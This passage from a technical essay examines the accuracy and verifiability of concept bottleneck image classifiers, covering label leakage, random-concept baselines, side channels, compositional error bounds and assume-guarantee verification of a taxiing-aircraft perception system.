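The answer changes with the original labels, which record what an annotator saw in each photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of classifier to name the species from these labels alone. The best was right 37.5 per cent of the time, yet bottleneck models on the same benchmark routinely exceed 70 per cent.

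The figure of 37.5 per cent isn't a strict ceiling, and Saralajew and colleagues treat it as the middle of a plausible range. Only one person labelled each photograph, so the labels contain mistakes, and a trained classifier may fall short of the best possible one, especially with fewer than 60 photographs per species. A detector can also pick up degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label discards. But the two kinds of label disagree on about 18 per cent of image–concept pairs, so a detector that reported only what was visible in each photograph could not reach the 95 per cent concept accuracy typical of these models.

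To find out where the extra accuracy comes from, they limited how much of the photograph a detector could use for each score, then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores.

| What each score can draw on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| One patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
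| One patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With 33-pixel patches, predicting the species from the concept scores was about as accurate as predicting it from the per-photograph labels. This suggests that detectors with a wider view recognise the species and output its usual concepts. But some of the drop in accuracy must come from poorer detection, because small patches can't show a bird's shape or a large pattern. Saralajew and colleagues also caution that changing the network may have changed more than the field of view.

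Hard scores would not prevent this, because a correct list of species-wide concepts identifies the species by design. For an ordinary bottleneck trained on species-wide labels, the species could be recovered from soft scores with 69.0 per cent accuracy and from hard scores with 68.5 per cent.

### Accuracy in current models

Recent models have narrowed the gap with ordinary networks, mostly by using far more concepts. In Label-free CBM (2023), GPT-3 suggests the concepts and CLIP scores them. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses an object detector to check whether each suggested concept is visible. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) extracts concepts from a trained network's activity and keeps only the strongest few for each image.

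Schrodi and colleagues compared these designs on ImageNet (1,000 classes of everyday things), the bird photographs, and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). The last three columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Concepts used per ImageNet image | ImageNet | Birds | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 80.9 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| Label-free CBM | 4,238 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 50.7 |
| VLG-CBM | 3,019 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 51.7 |
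| Discovered concepts, all used | 3,000 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 |
| Discovered concepts, strongest only | 42 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 51.2 |

The loss is between one and three points in every row. The last row is the most useful for verification, since a person could look through 42 concepts but not 4,000. Saralajew and colleagues measured 72.6 per cent accuracy on the bird dataset for a jointly trained bottleneck that learned from human concept labels.

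One recent result appears to reverse the gap, but it doesn't show that deciding through concepts improves accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared their bottleneck model with a linear probe, here a linear classifier that names the class directly from a pretrained network's features, on 11 datasets. The bottleneck model was more accurate on all 11, averaging 78.4 per cent against 76.3. But in its training data, a concept can be marked present only if it is on the list for the image's true class. The concept labels therefore carry class information that the detector learns to reproduce, as species-wide labels do for birds. A second version of CLIP also helped produce those labels.

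Other comparisons still show a clear gap. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe reached 91.3 per cent accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, while a bottleneck reached 82.3. Training f to imitate the probe raised the bottleneck to 85.5 per cent. Using a different vision-language model to score the concepts raised it to 90.1. With a stronger image network as well, the bottleneck reached 96.1 per cent and the probe reached 96.6. On Places365 with the original set-up, the gap was 12 points even after imitation training.

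### Roman law and random words

In many of these models, high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are good, because models with bad concepts can also achieve it. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) found that 512 random English words did just as well as 512 bird descriptions written by GPT-3. Tapli and colleagues built bottlenecks from meaningless strings of letters, and then from words taken from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. Both kinds exceeded 85 per cent accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes.

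Suppose a pretrained network describes an image by two features, z₁ and z₂, and the class depends on z₁. Two meaningless concepts receive the scores s₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂. Since s₁ + s₂ = 3z₁, a linear f can recover z₁ exactly by adding the scores and dividing by three.

Srivastava and colleagues prove the general version. Let the network have d features, and let k concepts each be a random weighted sum of them. Take any linear classifier on the original features, with weights w. The expected squared error of the best imitation that uses only the random concepts is at most

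λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Once there are as many concepts as features, the bottleneck no longer restricts a linear classifier at all. ResNet-50, the network behind the ImageNet results above, has 2,048 features, and Label-free CBM used more than twice as many concepts. The theorem assumes that f can use any weights it likes, so penalties that push most weights to zero weaken the effect.

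This makes accuracy much less useful to a verifier. If a model with random words as its concepts would also reach 85 per cent accuracy, then reaching 85 per cent with sensible concepts is no evidence that the model uses their meaning. The useful measure is the difference between the two accuracies, with the same number of concepts and the same limits on f. Tapli and colleagues recommend making this comparison standard.

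One way to widen the difference is to make the detector non-linear, so that f can't simply undo it. When Tapli and colleagues did this, using random words lowered the model's accuracy by about 25 points. The model still scored roughly 60 per cent on a task where guessing would give 1 per cent, so a non-linear detector reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Limiting the number of concepts works better. In the 2023 bird experiment, accuracy with random words dropped sharply when only 64 were allowed. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts, the average number with non-zero weight for each class. Their strictest setting is five. Schrodi and colleagues found that as they reduced the number of concepts allowed per image, accuracy fell quickly with random concepts but held up with discovered ones. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts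 in a tree, with a separate small set at each branch. The tree gained less from random concepts than a flat list did, though it still reached 75 per cent accuracy with them in one test.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) compares several designs and reports that accuracy always rose when each decision could use more concepts. According to *Clarity* (2026), a model can be accurate and use few concepts per decision, yet output concepts that are wrong for the image.

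Engineers can also screen a concept list before training. Tapli and colleagues use entropy to measure how evenly an image's similarity scores are spread over its 100 best-matching concepts. Relevant concepts should produce a few strong matches and therefore low entropy. On the ImageNet classes, relevant concepts scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57, where an even spread would score 4.61. On the birds, the human-written attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, so the method separates good lists from bad ones much less clearly there.

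### Four ways to recover accuracy

**Concept embeddings.** Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, describe how a concept embedding model builds the vectors that it passes to f. For each concept i, the network computes one vector for "present", ĉᵢ⁺, and another for "absent", ĉᵢ⁻. It then mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability p̂ᵢ:

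ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

A concept test checks only p̂ᵢ. The network computes both vectors from the image, so they can contain much more than the concept. Hill and colleagues found that the vector for "contains vegetables" can also record whether the vegetables are onions or carrots, although nobody had labelled either. They turn such details into extra concepts that people can inspect and correct, but f still receives vectors, which can contain more than those concepts.

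Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the decision depends on information that the concept scores p̂ᵢ leave out. On the birds, a concept embedding model was right 76.9 per cent of the time, while a linear classifier given only the model's concept scores was right 69.7 per cent of the time. With per-photograph labels, the gap grew from 7 points to 15. Giving the classifier the vectors closed most or all of the gap. Blurring the body part that a concept describes changed the model's answer in 19.4 per cent of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, so a person watching the scores would have seen almost no change.

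Embeddings also rule out the exhaustive check that hard scores allow. Setting p̂ᵢ to 1 by hand passes f the vector ĉᵢ⁺, which still varies from image to image, so an engineer who fixes every concept still may not know f's output.

**Side channels.** Other models add a separate path z from the image to f. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write all such designs, including concept embeddings, in one form:

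p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z), summed over every c and z.

Replacing p(z | x) with a distribution that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data, switches the side channel off. The sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs on which the answer stays the same. If the score is 0.9, a claim tested with the side channel off carries over to about nine answers in ten. An engineer could run the model both ways and flag the inputs on which the answers differ.

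The score is easy to estimate because it needs no labels. Debot and Marra bound the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more on n test inputs is at most 2e^(−2nε²). They give an interval of 58 to 62 per cent for a measured score of 60 per cent on 1,000 inputs, but at 95 per cent confidence their formula gives about 56 to 64 per cent.

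Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when it was unnecessary. In the task of adding two handwritten digits, the digits determine the sum, yet models with a neural-network f still used the side channel. When Debot and Marra penalised disagreement between the two modes, these models stopped relying on it and stayed accurate. For one model of celebrity photographs with a linear f, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. That model's largest weights moved from unnamed side-channel values to concepts such as grey hair. So some of the accuracy that developers credit to side channels is available without them.

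**Discovered concepts.** Taking concepts from a trained network's own activity avoids guessing what the network has learned, and Schrodi and colleagues lost less than two points on ImageNet this way. But a discovered concept comes as a set of image patches that activate it strongly, with no written specification to test against, so someone has to decide what the patches have in common. Schrodi and colleagues had GPT-4o name the concepts, but many of the descriptions were poor, especially for abstract concepts, and they rewrote the poor ones by hand.

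Having a foundation model label concepts from a written list keeps the specification but makes the labels less reliable. It can also be slow. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* estimates that labelling all of ImageNet with an object detector takes about 300 days on one graphics processor. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combine a vision-language model with a small number of expert labels, which they extend to similar images. Expert labels for 1 per cent of the data were enough to make the concepts more accurate than they were with the vision-language model's labels alone.

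**Richer predictors.** Replacing a linear f with a neural network lets it compute XOR without adding a new path from the image to the prediction. The concepts' specifications and tests still apply. f becomes harder to check by reading its weights, but if there are few concepts and their scores are hard, an engineer can still list every possible input and its output. Of the four options, this one weakens verification the least, but it can't make up for a missing concept.

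Some designs try to keep f readable by learning a set of logical rules and having the network select one based on the image. Each rule is easy to check, but Debot and Marra point out that the selection is itself a side channel. If one rule always output yes and another always output no, the selection alone could determine the outcome.

A simple f can also increase the need for a side channel. When the concepts suffice for the task but f is linear, the model can put combinations such as "a but not b" into the side channel. f then only has to add them up, so the formula looks transparent even though some of its inputs have no specification.

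### Is there a general trade-off?

The best-known argument against a general trade-off is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), in which she calls the belief that accuracy requires opacity a myth. When the data consist of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

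Rudin also argues that many models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and that a large set of good models is likely to include an interpretable one. She adds that people who can see how a model works can find and correct faults in the data, so interpretability can improve accuracy over time.

The results in this section are more compatible with Rudin's argument than they seem. Her examples with simple rules start from features that already have names, as f does in a bottleneck. The knee x-rays fit her argument well because doctors had already worked out which concepts decide the grade. She also argues that some good interpretable model probably exists, which can be true even if a particular list of concepts is inadequate.

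A fixed list of concepts necessarily limits how accurate the model can be. Adding concepts raises that limit, but someone has to think of them, define them and label examples of them. For bird species or everyday scenes, nobody has yet written a list that captures everything a network uses. Developers can therefore often avoid losing accuracy on tasks where experts already decide by named criteria, but they can do so much less often where people recognise things without being able to say how.

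Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove bounds that might seem to settle whether a set of concepts is complete. They start with a trained network, an encoder that turns one of its layers into concepts, and a decoder that rebuilds the layer from them. If the part of the network after that layer never magnifies a difference by more than a factor L, then

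smallest possible error ≤ error using the rebuilt layer ≤ L × rebuilding error.

The first two terms measure the error in reproducing the network's original outputs from the concepts. The first uses the best possible predictor, and the second uses the decoder followed by the rest of the network. The first can't be larger than the second, because the decoder route is one of the possible predictors. If L is 3 and the typical rebuilding error is 0.05, some predictor can reproduce the outputs from the concepts with a typical error of at most 0.15.

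This is completeness with respect to the model's outputs, but the fourth premise concerns the true labels. If a network mistakes every 30 sign for a 50, its concepts could still reproduce its answers perfectly. In a concept bottleneck model, the output is a function of the concept scores, so the smallest possible error is zero, whatever the scores mean. Random concepts can also pass. If there are at least as many random directions as the layer has features, a decoder can rebuild the layer exactly, and all three errors are zero.

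## From tested parts to a claim about the whole

The fifth premise is that, if an engineer has tested every detector and the concept list is sufficient for the task, the separate test results can be combined into a claim about the model's decisions. In the simplest case this is true, and the calculation is short.

Take the five groups of concepts in the road-sign model of Costa de Araujo and colleagues: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. Suppose the detector misreads each group on 1 per cent of images, and the final predictor f is an exact rule that gives the right answer whenever all five groups are right. A wrong answer then requires at least one misread group. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

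P(wrong answer) ≤ 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 5%.

This union bound holds however the errors are related. If no two groups ever fail on the same image, exactly 5 per cent of images have a misread group. If the errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. If all five groups fail on the same images, it is 1 per cent. Correlation between errors therefore raises overall accuracy but makes the errors harder to catch, as when the road-sign model read an ice warning as a perfect keep-right sign.

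The 5 per cent bound applies only to images like those in the tests. If dirt on the lens raises each group's error rate to 4 per cent, the bound rises to 20 per cent.

### Why not test the whole model?

Testing the whole model on the same kind of images takes far fewer labels. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it errs at most 5 per cent of the time, an engineer needs 59 tests without a mistake. To support the same claim through the parts, the engineer must show that all five error rates are at most 1 per cent. Five results at 95 per cent confidence are not enough, because the chance that at least one is misleading could be as high as 25 per cent. Raising each to 99 per cent confidence fixes this but takes 459 tests without a mistake per group. One image can test all five groups, but it needs five labels, so the engineer needs 2,295 labels instead of 59.

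Judging the whole model by its parts also leaves out cases where it reaches the right answer by luck from a faulty concept list. The road-sign model labelled 57 images correctly this way, and a test of the concepts alone would count them as failures.

Testing the parts is useful when the model will encounter combinations that the tests did not include. Five attributes with four values each form 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations but have only 20 values. At 300 tests each, testing every combination takes 307,200 images. Testing every value takes 6,000 checks, which 1,200 images can supply because each image shows one value of every attribute. If a road authority later introduces a sign that combines familiar values in a new way, the engineer can add a row to f and keep the old test results. An earlier whole-model test would give no information about the new sign.

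The saving depends on a condition. The errors of the detector for attribute i, written gᵢ, must depend only on that attribute's value:

P(gᵢ wrong | c₁, …, c₅) = P(gᵢ wrong | cᵢ).

Detectors that infer a blue jay's crown colour from its species break this condition, and testing each value on random combinations may not reveal the problem. Suppose a shape detector always fails on one combination. That combination is one of 256 with the same shape, so 300 random tests of the shape have a (255/256)³⁰⁰, or about 31 per cent, chance of missing it. If the combination is the roadworks sign, the model will not recognise any roadworks sign.

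Engineers can get partial protection by testing every pair of values, as software testers often do, because many faults appear when just two conditions occur together. Here there are 160 pairs, and each image covers ten, so 4,800 images give 300 tests of each pair. These tests catch a shape detector that fails on blue signs, but they can still miss one that fails only on blue signs with a number and an arrow.

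The same counting applies to training. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, compare training one network from input to output with training a system in meaningful parts. They describe cases where the single network needs exponentially more examples to reach the very high accuracy that self-driving cars require. They constructed these cases, so the results don't show that the saving is usually this large.

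### An error bound for a learned predictor

The calculation with five groups assumed yes-or-no errors and an exact rule, but many models pass on probabilities and learn f from data. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for one such design.

Its detector gives a probability for each value of each attribute, such as 0.9 for "triangular" and 0.1 for "round". Its f is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents how likely each combination of attributes and class is. Engineers can learn the circuit from data or build it from written rules. With p̂ for the model's probabilities and a for a list of K attribute values, the model computes

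p̂(y | x) = Σ p̂(y | a) · p̂(a₁ | x) · … · p̂(a_K | x), summed over every a.

The bound measures errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When an image has one correct value, the distance is the probability the model gives to the wrong values.

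Let εₖ be the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities for attribute k. Let ε_f be the distance between the circuit's joint distribution of attributes and classes and the true one. The theorem is

ε_whole ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_K + 2ε_f.

To see where the terms come from, imagine a hybrid model that reads the attributes perfectly but keeps the learned circuit.

1. The real model and the hybrid differ only in their attribute probabilities. Feeding two distributions through the same circuit can't move them further apart, so the distance between the two models is at most the distance between the predicted and true attribute distributions. If the attributes are independent given the image, this is at most ε₁ + … + ε_K.
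2. The hybrid and the truth differ only in the class probabilities for each attribute list. Their average distance is at most Σ p(a) · d(p̂(y | a), p(y | a)), where d is total variation distance and p is the true probability.
3. The circuit can be wrong about how common each attribute list is as well as about the classes. Replacing p(a) with the circuit's own p̂(a) costs at most ε_f. Comparing the circuit's joint distribution with the true one costs at most another ε_f, which explains the factor of 2.
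4. The distance from the real model to the truth is at most the sum of the two distances.

With five attributes at 0.01 each and a circuit at 0.005, the bound is 0.06. If f is an exact rule, steps 2 and 3 add nothing, so the bound is 0.05, as before.

These distances differ from error rates. A detector that always gives the correct value a probability of 0.6 never makes a mistake, but its distance is 0.4. Three such detectors push the bound to 1.2, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1. Converting the result back into an error rate also loosens the bound. If each image has one correct class, the model can answer wrongly only when it gives that class a probability of at most one half, so the error rate is at most twice ε_whole. A bound of 0.06 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 12 per cent.

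Chen and colleagues report average distances for a bottleneck with the same kind of attribute detector and a linear f. The fourth column below is these distances multiplied by the number of attributes, which is the detectors' share of the bound. The last two columns show accuracy in per cent for the model with a learned circuit and for an ordinary network.

| Task | Attributes | Average distance | Detectors' share of the bound | Circuit model | Ordinary network |
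|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 4 | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Sum of two digits | 2 | 0.0058 | 0.012 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Animals | 4 | 0.0775 | 0.31 | 87.3 | 93.4 |
| Celebrity faces | 5 | 0.1759 | 0.88 | 33.7 | 37.0 |

The bound is informative for road signs and digits, where both models are nearly perfect anyway. For faces, it guarantees almost nothing.

### When the assumptions fail

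The theorem relies on two assumptions that Chen and colleagues call mild. One is that the attributes are complete, meaning that they suffice to determine the class probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by removing one road-sign attribute at a time. Accuracy fell only slightly without colour or shape but sharply without the symbol or the text, since no other attribute separates a 30 sign from a 50 sign.

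An incomplete list of attributes adds another term to the bound, the average distance between the true class probabilities and the best prediction from the true attributes. If 30 and 50 speed-limit signs are equally common and the list omits their text, this term is 0.5 for those signs. Tests of the individual detectors can't reveal it, because it remains even if every detector is perfect. An engineer has to test the whole model, or at least a predictor trained on the true attributes.

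The other assumption is that the attributes are independent given the image. This holds trivially for a clear photograph, which determines every attribute. But suppose a blurred photograph shows either a warning sign (triangular, red border) or a keep-right sign (round, blue), with equal probability. Perfect detectors give 50 per cent to each shape and each colour. The model multiplies these, so it gives 25 per cent to each of the two real possibilities, 25 per cent to a blue triangle, and 25 per cent to a round sign with a red border. Half its probability goes to signs that the photograph can't show, so the true error can be as large as 0.5 even though every εₖ is zero.

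The assumption therefore fails on the unclear images where a safety engineer most needs the bound. Chen and colleagues also question it, citing work suggesting that it limits what a model can express and may encourage reasoning shortcuts. They leave the issue to future research.

A further difficulty is that, after training the detector and the circuit separately, they train both together on the class labels alone, with no penalty for misreading attributes. For animals, this raised the accuracy of the model with a learned circuit from 68.5 to 87.3 per cent. Some of that gain could be leakage, and any distances measured before this stage no longer apply. However, when the finished model was right, the attribute list that contributed most to its answer almost always matched the true one. Engineers who want to use the bound should still remeasure every εₖ after the last round of training.

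### Robustness depends on the detectors

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a companion result about small adversarial changes to an image. On average, the largest shift such a change can cause in the class probabilities is no more than the sum of the largest shifts it can cause in each attribute's probabilities, and the circuit adds nothing to this bound.

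This follows from step 1 of the derivation above, because the original and altered images go through the same circuit, which can't increase the distance between them. The result needs only the independence assumption, which the model satisfies by design when it multiplies its own attribute probabilities. It holds even if the attributes don't suffice for the task or the circuit is incorrect, because the theorem compares the model only with itself. A linear f lacks this guarantee, since large weights can turn a small change in a concept score into a large change in the answer.

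This helps a verifier by reducing a question about the whole model to one question per detector. But each question is still about a neural network that takes in pixels, and the bound may be too weak to use. If an attacker can shift each of five attributes by 0.2, the shifts sum to 1, which allows any change.

Chen and Zhao also propose a way to tolerate some misread attributes, based on error-correcting codes. Their model groups each class's usual attribute lists with similar lists that rarely occur. If lists for different classes always differ in at least d attributes, the model can tolerate up to (d − 1)/2 misread attributes, rounded down. If d is 3, for example, it can tolerate one.

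Road signs show how demanding this is. In the five groups of Costa de Araujo and colleagues, roadworks and yield signs differ only in the symbol, so d is 1 and the model can't tolerate any errors. Tolerating a single misread attribute would require more redundancy in the concept list or in the signs themselves.

### Proving one part while assuming another

A safety engineer may want a proof that something never happens, not a bound on how often it does. Assume-guarantee reasoning builds such proofs from triples ⟨A, M, P⟩ of an assumption, a component and a property. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for combining two components is:

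if ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩.

Here "true" means no assumption, and M₁ ‖ M₂ means the two components running together. For a road-sign model, M₁ is f, M₂ is the camera and detector, A is "the concept scores are correct", and P is "the answer is correct". With hard scores and a short concept list, a computer can prove the first triple by checking every possible input to f, but the second triple is harder to prove.

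Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply the rule to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line from a camera image. The controller steers using only these estimates, so the system is much like a concept bottleneck, with the controller as f. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

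The researchers divided each quantity into ranges. In the coarsest version, three ranges of position and three of heading give nine possible estimates. They first proved that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct, which rules out faults in the controller. An algorithm then found the situations in which the aircraft breaks a limit, worked backwards to the estimates that lead there, and excluded them. The result is the weakest assumption, which allows every sequence of estimates that is certain to keep the aircraft safe.

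The result is more lenient than requiring every estimate to be correct. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to one side and has turned between about 12 and 35 degrees in one direction. The network may report both correctly, or it may get one wrong by reporting the position as "centred" or the heading as "straight". The other six possible estimates are forbidden. Costa de Araujo and colleagues left the pass thresholds for their concept tests open. This method offers a principled way to set such requirements, based on which mistakes the rest of the system can tolerate.

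The assumptions were also small. In the coarsest version, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 positions, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues do not prove the second triple. They call a proof infeasible because it would require a mathematical model of the camera, the lighting and everything else that affects the image. Instead, they use the assumption as a monitor that checks the estimates while the aircraft is moving and aborts if a forbidden sequence appears. A separate model checker confirmed that the system with the monitor never breaks either limit.

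That proof doesn't show how often the aircraft will reach the end of the taxiway. The monitor has no access to the true position, so it must block any sequence that might be dangerous. As the journey gets longer, the chance that the monitor has aborted it approaches certainty, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The estimates behind this calculation came from 11,108 images. When the aircraft was well to one side of the centre line, the network wrongly classified it as centred in 40 per cent of cases, and when it was well to the other side, in 68 per cent. The safety claim holds only if the model of how the aircraft moves is correct and stopping is safe.

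### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) study the same network but calculate the probability of an error. They use a set of test images to count how often the network gives each estimate for each true position and heading. They then combine these frequencies with models of the controller and the aircraft to compute the chance of breaking a limit.

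They did this separately for bright and dark images because the network was right about the heading in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. The table gives the worst-case chance of an error, in per cent, over two stretches of 20 time steps each. The aircraft has at least a 90 per cent chance of starting in the stated condition. In the last row, the lighting varies at random from step to step, with bright and dark in the same proportions as in the full set of images.

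| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8 | 57.0 |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1 | 69.4 |
| Mixed throughout | 30.7 | 46.2 |

An engineer who tested on the mixed images would have estimated the risk from a good start at about 31 per cent, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A part's error rate is therefore of little use unless we also know the test conditions.

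Watson and colleagues also give a rule for longer journeys. Suppose each stretch has an error chance of at most ε when it starts from a certain condition, and always leaves the aircraft in that condition again if no error occurs. Then k stretches have an error chance of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The formula has the same form as the one for independent errors, but it holds without independence because the condition guaranteed at the end of one stretch is what the next stretch assumes. For bright stretches with ε = 0.01, the bound is 9.6 per cent after ten stretches and 63 per cent after a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark, the smallest ε in the example is 0.306, and the bound passes 50 per cent after two stretches.

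Their other example, a simulated model racing car, shows why engineers accept such loose bounds. Tests of three kinds of track segment give a bound for every track built from them, and there are 81 possible sequences of just four segments. The analysis also showed that the car's weakness was left turns. From a good start, the worst-case chance of an error over four segments was 33.8 per cent for left turns, 6.9 per cent for right turns and zero for straights. A designer could keep the car to tracks without left turns until someone fixes that weakness.

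These calculations assume that the measured frequencies are exact and that the network's estimates depend only on the lighting and the aircraft's current position and heading. But consecutive video frames look alike. If a patch of worn paint misleads the network in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, while the calculations treat the errors in each frame as independent. A run of identical mistakes is more dangerous than the same number scattered along the taxiway, so the true risk could be higher than calculated. Watson and colleagues advise treating the absolute numbers with caution.

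### Writing requirements in concepts

Nobody can write "the image contains a stop sign" as a condition on pixels, so *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses a second network as part of the requirement. This specification network only detects whether the image shows a stop sign. The requirement for a driving network is then that it must slow the car down if the specification network detects a stop sign.

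Their tool translates both networks into one logical formula and searches for an image that breaks the requirement. If no such image exists, the requirement holds for every possible input. The same method can exclude unrealistic images by using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. An autoencoder does badly on images unlike its training data, so the requirement can cover only the images it reproduces well.

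Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on handwritten digits and road signs. The networks were tiny. The one tested against the main road-sign requirement had three hidden layers of 12 neurons and took 256-pixel images. Across 50 tasks, the tool proved that every road-sign classifier gave the right class whenever the specification network recognised that class. One other task ran out of time, and the tool found counterexamples in all the rest. The researchers had not trained the networks to meet the requirements.

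The 50 proofs show that two networks agree, but not that either recognises road signs. If both miss a stop sign behind a branch, the requirement still holds even though the car doesn't stop. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks. Any driving network would also meet the requirement if the specification network never output yes, so an engineer must also test that the specification network recognises real signs.

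A concept bottleneck has a built-in specification network, its concept detector. The requirement "if the stop-sign score is yes, slow down" applies only to f, and a computer can check it almost instantly when there are a few hard scores. The proof takes much less computation, but it doesn't independently check the detector, because the model and the requirement share the same one.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP to supply the concepts. A concept's strength is the similarity between CLIP's representation of the image and its representation of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". Their specification language, Con-spec, is used to write requirements that compare the strengths of two concepts, for example that "wheels" must be stronger than "ears" whenever a classifier labels an image "truck".

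The proof would be far too large if it included all of CLIP, so the researchers learned a linear map from the classifier's internal representation, a list of 512 numbers, to CLIP's. The proof then includes only this map and the classifier's last layer, which is also linear. Comparing two similarities to the same image is linear too, because the length of the image's representation cancels out. A standard solver handled each requirement in seconds, even though the classifier is a full-sized image network.

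The proof covers every point in a chosen region of those 512 numbers. To define the region for trucks, the researchers took the lowest and highest value of each number across images that the classifier had labelled "truck". The solver can then prove that the requirement holds throughout the region or find the point that violates it most.

The next photograph of a truck may fall outside the region, and many points in the region may correspond to no photograph at all. The map is also imperfect, accounting for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's representation on test images. In one example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when given the photograph directly, but translating the classifier's representation into CLIP's also gave a ship. A concept reading taken from the classifier's own representation can thus repeat the classifier's mistake, and the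 requirement may hold for the wrong object. Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to this reading of the concepts.

Searching for counterexamples is less ambitious than proving that none exist. *Attack logics, not outputs* describes attacks on rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" and proves that the set of outputs such an attack searches for is never larger than in an ordinary attack. An ordinary attack succeeds whenever the answer stops being "stop sign". An attack on the rule also requires the network to keep reporting "red" and "octagonal", so it accepts only some of those outcomes. The theorem doesn't establish that the search is faster, since a smaller set of outputs can be harder to reach, and the paper has no experiments.

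A counterexample of this kind proves that the network's outputs break the rule on that image, but it doesn't show which output is wrong. For example, the altered sign may have turned grey while the concept probe still outputs "red". If the search finds no counterexample, the rule may still fail on an image the search didn't try.

### Shorter proofs from known structure

All these methods use known structure to avoid checking every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much knowing the structure helps. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to identify the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the list. A list of four numbers from 0 to 63 requires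 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs.

Knowing how the network works can make the proof shorter. If the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies that number to the output, a proof can bound each step separately without going through all the lists. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this knowledge to different degrees and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it led to a tighter bound on accuracy.

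The main obstacle was that small errors accumulate. A trained network never follows its mechanism exactly, and the deviations have no pattern that a proof can use. A short proof must assume the worst case for each deviation and add these up, much as the union bound does for five concept groups, so the guarantee weakens even if the deviations mostly cancel out in practice.

A concept bottleneck supplies some of this structure in advance. The decision goes through five named attributes by design, so a proof about f can rely on that from the start. The detector has no such internal division, so a short proof about it would require someone to work out how it recognises a triangle.

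## Which design flaws become findable

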